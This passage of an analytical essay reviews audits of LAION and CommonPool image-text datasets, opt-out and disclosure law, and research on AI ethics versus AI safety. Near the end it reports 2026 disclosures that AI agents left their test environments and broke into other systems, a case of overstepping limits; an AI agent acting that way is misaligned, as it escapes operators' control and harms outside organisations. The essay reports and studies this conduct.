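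The scores come from a single program, and some are debatable. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many people would consider a hostile political opinion rather than hate speech. If the program makes the same mistakes on both datasets, the comparison between them still holds, but the count of 8 million is wrong.

The audit also found that LAION's safety tags missed harmful captions because they rated only the picture. Among pairs the tags classed as safe, 0.24 per cent had a caption that was probably hateful. Some harmless pictures had captions describing sexual violence against women. A caption filter would catch many of these.

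### When more data helped and when it hurt

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) examined whether more data changes how a model treats people. It compared 14 publicly available CLIP-style models, some trained on LAION-400M and others on the 2-billion-pair English set. The test images were portraits of 597 people who had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. All wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression.

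The program compared each portrait with eight texts, "a photo of a human being" and seven others that replaced "human being" with "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". It turned the cosine similarities into probabilities by multiplying each by 100, taking the exponential and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Small differences in similarity can therefore become large differences in probability. If "criminal" scores 0.25, "human being" 0.23 and the rest far less, "criminal" gets a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 per cent.

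The table shows the result for one of the smaller models.

| Share of portraits labelled "criminal" | Trained on 400 million pairs | Trained on 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% | 49% |
| Latino men | 84% | 38% |
| White men | 63% | 27% |
| Asian men | 42% | 10% |
| Black women | 44% | 33% |
| Latina women | 21% | 14% |
| White women | 13% | 21% |
| Asian women | 7% | 2% |

In the smaller model, more data helped every group except white women, though the model still labelled Black men "criminal" nearly twice as often as white men. In the largest model, which has almost three times as many parameters, more data instead raised the share labelled "criminal" by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. For these men, "criminal" mostly replaced the less serious accusation "suspicious person", since "human being" did not become less likely and the other labels were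 hardly ever chosen. "Human being" did become less likely for white men and for women of every group except Asian women.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of this work, reports that the same increase in data raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

Birhane and colleagues concede that someone could reverse the results by choosing other labels or another synonym for "human being". The labels are also an odd set to choose from, because people seldom caption a photograph "human being". Unsmiling portraits may resemble police photographs, which would raise the rate of "criminal" labels for everyone but would not explain why the rate is so much higher for Black and Latino men. Only one design of large model was available with both amounts of training data, so the study cannot show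 that large models in general get worse with more data. It does show that more data does not reliably remove racial bias.

In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the traits that models associate with faces, such as trustworthiness. Models trained on larger datasets reproduced subtler human prejudices, and their overall pattern of judgements was closer to people's. More examples help a model to learn whatever regularities the captions contain, including prejudices too faint to show up in a smaller sample.

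### Whose pictures the filter removes

Unlike the audits of LAION, which looked at what the filter let through, Hong and colleagues examined what it left out. They used CommonPool, a similar public collection of 12.8 billion pairs, because its unfiltered data are available. It comes from DataComp, a project that invites researchers to compete at filtering. The team applied the usual CLIP filter to a sample of 12.8 million pairs and kept the best-scoring 30 per cent.

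Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions that mentioned other groups. In a subset of pictures with a single face, software labelled 142 faces male for every 100 it labelled female before filtering, and 164 afterwards. The filter was especially likely to remove pictures of older women and younger men. English captions passed 48 per cent of the time. They made up 35.5 per cent of the sample before filtering and, by these figures, about 57 per cent afterwards. Material from pages hosted in Western countries also passed more often, and part of that difference remained when only English captions were compared.

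Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter often removed more from groups that were already scarce. The pattern was less consistent for race. Pictures that CLIP grouped with Black faces passed the filter most often, and those it grouped with Asian faces least often.

The differences have several possible causes. A group's pictures might come from websites with worse alt text, in which case even an unbiased filter would remove more of them. The researchers also had to guess gender from faces and identity from keywords. The language result also applies only partly to LAION-5B, because LAION used a multilingual version of CLIP for captions in other languages. Whatever the cause, the filtered data contains fewer pictures of these groups than the web did.

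The filter also favoured professional pictures. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, probably because they sell pictures by describing them accurately. *The New York Times* and a marketplace where teachers sell worksheets also had high pass rates. Calling the surviving pairs "high-quality" hides that much of their quality comes from the work of people who sell pictures and did not agree to this use.

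### Illegal and private pictures

In December 2023 David Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He identified 3,226 suspected entries by comparing digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION had tried to remove illegal pictures with CLIP, but CLIP only measures how closely a picture resembles something, and some illegal pictures got through.

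That is fewer than one entry in a million, but every copy harms the children in these pictures. LAION took both datasets offline. In August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations that hold lists of known images. These lists grow as the organisations find more images, so LAION would have to repeat the check. As with the face datasets withdrawn in 2019, LAION could not delete other people's copies or the models that developers had already trained.

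LAION's size did not protect it, just as size had not protected 80 Million Tiny Images, which its makers withdrew in 2020 partly because nobody could inspect it. Thiel's method can find the worst pictures in a dataset without anyone inspecting them all, but only if someone has already identified those pictures. It cannot find new abuse images, or pictures that are harmful only because the person in them never agreed to their release.

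In a 2025 study, Hong and colleagues examined about 0.1 per cent of CommonPool. They found thousands of pictures of identity documents, including credit cards, passports and birth certificates, and more than 800 job-application documents that they could link to real people. They estimated that the full dataset contained hundreds of millions of pictures with personal information. The dataset's makers had used a program to blur faces, but it missed an estimated 102 million of them.

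*DataComp* (2023) reports that models trained on pictures with blurred faces could still guess race and gender from faces much better than chance.

The people in these pictures had put a CV or a family photograph on a website for some other purpose, often years before web-scale datasets existed, so they had no chance to refuse this use. Deleting a picture now breaks LAION's link to it and prevents future downloads, but does not affect copies already downloaded.

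### Opt-outs and the politics of the remaining text

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the programs that may not copy their pages, and the companies that run those programs have mostly chosen to obey it. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would do so. The file applies only to future visits, and people pictured on a site cannot use it to refuse unless they own the site.

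A German photographer who found his work in LAION's list sued to have it removed. In September 2024 a Hamburg court dismissed the case because European copyright law lets research organisations copy works for analysis.

Refusals also matter for language models, which developers train on text from the same archive. Filtered versions of Common Crawl supplied more than 80 per cent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's first Llama model. Text filters have shown the same kinds of bias as CLIP. Hong and colleagues cite a study which found that GPT-3's quality filter was more likely to approve writing from larger, wealthier and urban schools.

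Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of these sites, 10.6 per cent blocked GPTBot, as did a quarter of the top thousand. The researchers also examined 3,668 news outlets that the rating website Media Bias/Fact Check had classified.

| News outlets | Share that block GPTBot |
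|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

If a crawler found equal amounts of text from neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and obeyed these refusals, neutral text would fall from 33 to 19 per cent of the total and right-leaning text would rise to 44 per cent. No one would have chosen this mix. It would result from publishers deciding separately about their own sites, where careful publishers had more to protect.

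The actual shift so far is smaller. In FineWeb, a popular cleaned version of Common Crawl, the share of text from sites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti class as hyperpartisan rose from 27.7 per cent in 2020 to 31.0 per cent in 2025. They do not attribute this rise to the refusals, and the web itself may have changed. Their definition is also broad, counting a site as hyperpartisan if the people who shared it on Twitter were mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans. It may include university and church sites, since the word pairs that distinguished the left-leaning text included "Yale" with "student", and those that distinguished the right-leaning text included "Jesus" with "God".

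They also found that the refusals had not lowered the educational quality of FineWeb. The share of text that a model rated as educational rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since.

A company can pay to get around a publisher's block on crawlers. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers block most AI crawlers but let in those of OpenAI, which has licensing agreements with them. Makers of open datasets can seldom afford such deals. If this continues, public datasets will lose reliable news while the richest companies keep it, and outsiders will be able to measure bias only in the public datasets.

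### The makers' case for open datasets

LAION argues in its defence that nobody could have made these discoveries about a private dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues point out that Google trained models on 1.8 billion and 6.6 billion image-text pairs without releasing the data, and argue that secrecy prevents researchers from tracing a model's faults to their causes. LAION published its data, code and a search tool, and invited people to report problems.

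Every study of LAION's contents depended on the dataset's public release, and LAION changed its tags after one study and removed links after another. Birhane and colleagues, who criticised the data, still commended LAION in 2021 for giving outsiders a first look at the kind of data that large companies keep hidden. Companies' private data may be no cleaner. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* reports that a model trained on LAION-400M gave people offensive labels slightly less often than OpenAI's model did.

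Openness makes audits possible, but that does not justify every way of being open. LAION released its first dataset under a licence that allowed almost any use, and told users that the pictures remained under their own copyright. Birhane and colleagues objected that this passed responsibility to the users, and suggested a restrictive licence for research only. Such a licence would have allowed all of the audits described here. It would also have given people in the pictures some protection from commercial use, although companies that ignored LAION's advice against such use might have ignored a licence too.

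Auditing also costs far more than collecting. Just downloading the English part of LAION-5B takes 6.2 terabytes of storage, and the 2023 audit covered only about 0.5 per cent of its captions because the researchers could not afford more. Without funding for auditors, a public dataset can go unexamined for years. LAION-5B had been online for 21 months when Thiel reported the abuse images.

### What the law makes companies disclose

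Datasheets had asked dataset makers for this kind of information since 2018, but completing one was voluntary. Two laws now require some of it.

The European Union's AI Act obliges anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, companies must name the large public datasets they used and state whether they also used licensed data, data from their own users or text written by other models. For data they scraped themselves, they must list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can give a shorter list. They must also explain how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal material. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027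 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of examples, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. The law sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, and in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law.

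Early statements that OpenAI and Anthropic posted for California describe types of sources, such as public web pages and licensed data, but do not list individual datasets. The companies disclose that the data include personal information, but not whose it is or how much there is.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025, partly because the researchers had made the criteria stricter. Training data remained one of the areas where companies disclosed least. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and the image generator Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business.

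These summaries would help with some of the problems the audits uncovered. If a company names LAION-5B, researchers can look up what is known about it, and a publisher can check whether its domain is listed. But no summary of sources would have revealed the rise in hateful captions, or the loss of pictures of older women during filtering. To detect such changes, outsiders need a sample of the data from before and after filtering, along with the filtering thresholds, and neither law requires companies to provide these.

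## 2020 to 2026: does AI research still neglect social effects?

Crawford and Calo's article claimed that AI researchers neglected social effects and that fear of future AI distracted from present harms, but it included no measurements of either. Since 2020 several groups have tested these claims, mostly by reading or sorting conference papers, because machine-learning researchers publish most of their main results at conferences.

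### What the most cited papers mention

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every quality presented as desirable. They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a social need and how much it discussed possible harm.

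Of the 100 papers, 68 never mentioned a social need and 17 named one without explaining the connection. The other 15 justified the connection, four of them rigorously. Only two papers mentioned any possible harm, and one of those did not discuss it. The other 98 included papers on identifying people in pictures, swapping faces and generating video, although other researchers had already studied harmful uses of these methods.

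The papers most often praised performance (96 papers), generalisation (89), building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). None mentioned justice or autonomy. Birhane and colleagues argue that these technical values involve social choices. Authors usually measure performance as average accuracy, which can hide failures on small groups, as Gender Shades had shown.

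The grades depend on judgement, but pairs of readers who separately graded 40 per cent of the papers agreed fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for harm. The choice of papers limits the finding more. Highly cited papers show what the field rewards, which may differ from what most researchers do. Many of them also present general methods, such as a faster way to train a model, which leave little to say about specific harms. The sample ends in 2019, before conferences began to ask for a discussion of harms.

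Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using lists of words that signal ten values, including fairness and social implications. Computer-vision abstracts still emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty. Over the decade, AI abstracts expressed seven of the ten values more often, which Jiang and colleagues take to mean that researchers had begun to state their values more clearly. More frequent mentions of fairness would therefore be weak evidence that researchers had changed their priorities.

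### When a conference asked about harm

For its 2020 meeting, NeurIPS required authors to discuss the possible good and bad consequences of their work. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Authors opted out in about 10 per cent of the papers, some writing only "Not applicable". They opted out in a quarter of theory papers but only 2 per cent of applied papers, a reasonable difference because the organisers had told theorists that they could. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had 4,337. Statements in computer-vision papers, which include work on faces and surveillance, averaged 166 words, slightly below the overall average.

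Authors used words for "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement and words for "negative" 3.6 times. These counts are a crude measure of candour, since a sentence promising to reduce a negative effect adds to the negative count. Ashurst and colleagues also point out that authors had reason to play down harms in a document that reviewers would read.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and encouraged authors to discuss negative effects anywhere in the paper. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 32.9 per cent. They checked 12 of the other 1,566 papers by hand and found no discussion that the search had missed. With so small a sample, up to about 22 per cent of those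 other papers could still contain one, which would raise the true share to just under half. Both shares are far below the 90 per cent of the year before and far above the two papers in 100 that Birhane and colleagues had found, though the two samples are not strictly comparable.

Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the discussions. Only 11 per cent proposed a way to reduce the harm they described, and in 2.2 per cent the authors had carried one out. In 14 per cent, the authors attributed the danger to malicious users. Others attributed it to biased data or to use of the method outside its intended setting. These explanations can be true, but they leave the problem to someone else. Many discussions also dwelt on benefits, although the conference had asked about harms.

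NeurIPS still requires a checklist and rejects any paper without one, but an answer of "No" or "N/A" is generally not a reason for rejection, according to the instructions reprinted in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026). Authors who give either answer on social effects should explain why. Much research is foundational, according to the guidance on this question reprinted in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), but authors should point out any direct path to a harmful use. ICML later introduced its own requirement for impact statements, according to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024).

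Researchers at the University of Aberdeen examined 73,922 answers that authors gave on such forms for the 2025 meeting of EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the possibility of risks or social effects from their work, and that 6 per cent of the checklists contained contradictory answers. Some of those authors were probably right about their own papers, but a form that accepts "no risk" without penalty cannot distinguish them from authors who did not think about it.

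### Counting ethics papers and safety papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure whether researchers have made social effects their subject, which a requirement to add a paragraph does not show. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify the main focus of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. AI ethics research meant work on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI safety research meant work on highly capable systems that might pursue the wrong goals, help people do serious damage or escape control. A second pass removed papers in which the topic was only a side note.

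| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |

The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, but their share of all conference papers remained between about 5 and 7 per cent. If that share had stayed at its 2020 level, there would have been 923 ethics papers in 2025, 290 fewer than the actual number. About two-thirds of the increase therefore came from the growth of the conferences, and the rest came from the larger share.

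Whether the number of studies or their share matters more depends on the claim. Someone harmed by a police risk score benefits from a good study of that score, however many papers are published on other subjects. By that standard, researchers do much more than they did in 2020. But Crawford and Calo were writing about the field's priorities, and the share is a better guide to those. There is no obviously correct share, and these figures cannot show whether 6 per cent is too little.

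Crawford and Calo asked for studies of systems in use, and Silva and Oduro recorded how many papers drew on such studies.

| Share of papers that use | Ethics | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Studies of people | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Audits | 4.9% | 0.4% |

By these percentages, about 220 papers in six years drew on deployed systems, or roughly one in 300 accepted papers. Surveillance and policing were the main subject of 27 papers, and labour and data work of 58. The largest ethics topics were fairness and privacy, and many papers on them can report an improved score without studying an organisation that uses the system. The model had only titles and abstracts, and the second pass covered only ethics and safety papers, so the true numbers are higher, but they would have to be many times higher for such research to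 be common.

Silva and Oduro found that 78 per cent of ethics abstracts, but only 11 per cent of safety abstracts, mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups. Their classification rules explain part of this gap. Catastrophic risk alone did not count as such a harm, so a paper on preventing an AI-assisted pandemic could be among the 89 per cent of safety papers counted as mentioning none. The model also classified research on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. The 11 per cent figure therefore shows how seldom safety researchers discuss harms such as discrimination, but is little evidence of how much they care about human welfare.

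The sorting seems fairly reliable. A second model agreed with the first on 98 per cent of decisions about whether a paper belonged to either field. The two agreed less well on whether the topic was central to a paper, scoring 0.46 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), so the exact counts are uncertain. Silva and Oduro also left out journals, workshops and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Researchers publish many dataset audits in those tracks, so the count misses much of the work that grew out of the 2016 article.

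The totals are some evidence that safety research did not displace ethics research. The share of papers in neither field fell from about 95 to 88 per cent, while the ethics share rose slightly, so safety's gain came from the rest of machine learning. Ethics might still have grown faster without safety research if students who would have studied fairness chose safety instead, which a count of papers cannot rule out. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, ethics made up 4.2 per cent of papers in 2025 and safety 6.4 per cent.

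### Two groups that seldom work together

If the same people studied both AI safety and AI ethics, growth in one field would also help the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested whether they do, using 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keyword lists to classify each paper as safety, ethics or both, and classified authors by their papers. In 83.1 per cent of co-authorships, both authors came from the same field.

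Random pairing would have given about 50 per cent, so the separation is real. But the 83.1 per cent figure matches the published rates for each field, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, only if the calculation leaves out authors with keywords from both lists. These 2,328 authors were 51 per cent of those with at least two papers. A single keyword can put an author in this group, so many of them may not really link the two fields. Even so, the figure describes only the other half, whose keywords all came from one list.

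Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, and they call the connection fragile. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from how researchers collaborate in general.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at the content of papers instead. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed the 95.4 per cent of papers that scored 1 or 2 on both scales as disengaged.

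Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score only shows that a paper did not discuss the other field. A paper on explaining loan refusals, for example, has no particular reason to mention runaway AI. Among the 163 remaining papers, 72 set the two agendas side by side, 59 substantively combined them and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side (1.48 against 0.34 per cent). Both fields also worked on some of the same problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, missing information about data and whose values a system should follow.

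### Whether extinction headlines distract the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's risks and benefits.

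The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with the group that read nothing.

| | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

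If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers would be negative. The only negative one, in Study 2, came close to significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.051), but it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so without a correction about three or four would appear significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, even if none were true. After the correction, only the increase of 0.18 remained clearly significant. The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but in Study 3 people in every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

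This is good evidence about how brief exposure to news affects the general public. It does not test the main worry of Crawford and Calo's successors, which is how researchers and officials use limited time and money. A person can rate two risks 9 out of 10, but a student can write only one thesis at a time, and money a grant agency spends on one risk is not available for the other. A closer test would ask funders to divide a fixed budget after reading one set of headlines or the other. Hoes and Gilardi cite the 2016 article for the concern that misguided fears may divert resources.

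### Evidence from budgets

The funding record is patchy and does not show a simple shift from fairness research to safety research. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. In 2023, after that programme had ended, the NSF and the philanthropic fund Open Philanthropy began a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems. The fairness programme had a fixed term, so this sequence does not by itself show that safety research displaced it. In early 2024 the NSF also opened a $16 million competition on the responsible design of technology, with the Ford Foundation among its partners.

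Private money for AI safety and for work on AI's social effects mostly came from different donors. Open Philanthropy funds safety research because it wants to reduce catastrophic risks, so its grants would probably not otherwise have gone to studies of hiring software. Ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million in November 2023 for work on AI in the public interest. In October 2025 another group of foundations pledged $500 million over five years for similar purposes.

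Companies matter more than any rivalry between research on AI's social effects and research on controlling future AI, because they employ so many of the researchers. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of papers with a company author, among the highly cited papers they studied, rose from 24 per cent for 2008 and 2009 to 55 per cent for 2018 and 2019. At companies, both fields have lost out to commercial priorities. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said she was forced out, while Google described her departure as a resignation. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team on controlling future AI, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time of the promise. These are only two cases, but they fit the view that product development competes with both fields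 more than the fields compete with each other.

### The case that safety displaced discrimination in policy

Silva and Oduro argue that the damage occurred in policy, where a small number of people decide which harms require action. The largest AI developers publish frameworks that state when a risk is serious enough to delay a model or add safeguards. Most of these frameworks set thresholds for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for a model that performs worse for Black users or disadvantages them in housing or employment. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

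Silva and Oduro quote leading figures who openly ranked AI's risks. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that other problems would stop mattering once everyone was extinct. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he saw digital intelligence replacing humans as a more serious threat than discrimination. Silva and Oduro object that whoever defines a catastrophe decides whose losses count as one. Of the 2,182 safety papers in their data, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

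Their best example is a harm that safety measures cause. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models harmless, work badly for speakers of African American English. A developer who measures only how much abuse a filter blocks will not notice that it also blocks these speakers' ordinary sentences. These papers described the problem as bias and were published as ethics research, so a safety team that reads only safety research could miss it.

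The argument explains what governments have done less well. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. That year, California's civil rights regulators also applied the state's discrimination rules to automated hiring tools. Legislators and regulators can evidently deal with both subjects at once.

US federal policy moved away from research on bias in 2025. In January President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI, which had required agencies to guard against discrimination. Staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF) then checked existing grants for words associated with diversity programmes, including "bias". In April the agency said it would stop funding projects on diversity, equity and inclusion or on misinformation, and it cancelled more than a thousand grants over the following weeks. Many of these were for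 science education and had nothing to do with AI. In June a federal judge ordered the NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology had documented unequal error rates in its tests of face recognition. In March 2025, according to *Wired*, it removed the terms "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from its agreement with outside researchers and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In July the White House told the institute to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. An order issued at the same time limited federal purchases of language models to those the government considers politically neutral, and agencies had until March 2026 to add this requirement to their purchasing rules.

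These documents still use the word "bias", but the new federal definition covers models that give politically slanted answers and not a classifier that fails on a third of darker-skinned women. The administration acted out of opposition to diversity programmes, and in June 2025 it also removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. Fear of superintelligence cannot explain the policy, because it cut back the language of safety research as well as that of bias research.

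### The case that the hypothetical risks became real

People who study catastrophic risk reject the premise that present harms are real and future ones imaginary. *Nature*, which had published Crawford and Calo, urged its readers in a 2023 editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies with a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite found that the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, a risk few people would accept when boarding an aircraft.

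The rule supports studying the risk but does not determine how to divide a budget. If any small probability of extinction outweighed every other harm, reducing discrimination would never deserve money, however severe the discrimination was. That would be true even if someone had made up the probability. Funders also need to know how much a project would lower the risk. An audit of a hiring tool can lead to a correction within months, as Gender Shades did with face software, but nobody can yet measure how much a safety paper reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

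Critics have also disputed how likely a loss of control is. As an example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2022 paper in which Raji and colleagues argue that fear of losing control assumes AI systems work, when many deployed systems fail at their basic task. The Chicago police list is a fair example of such a failure. The objection is now much weaker for the most capable systems. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had left their test environments and broken into other systems. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned formal investigations.

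These incidents show that keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set has become a practical problem with victims outside the company, though they do not show that extinction is likely. Research on ways to halt an AI system, such as Google's proposed "red button", now looks more urgent than it did in 2016.

The incidents should also be studied in the way Crawford and Calo proposed, because they involve a system in use and people who never agreed to its use. Safety researchers have published little such work at the main conferences. In Silva and Oduro's count, 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, although the count omits the preprints and company reports that many researchers in this field publish. An outsider studying a break-in by an AI agent would need records from the company that ran the agent and the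 organisations it entered.
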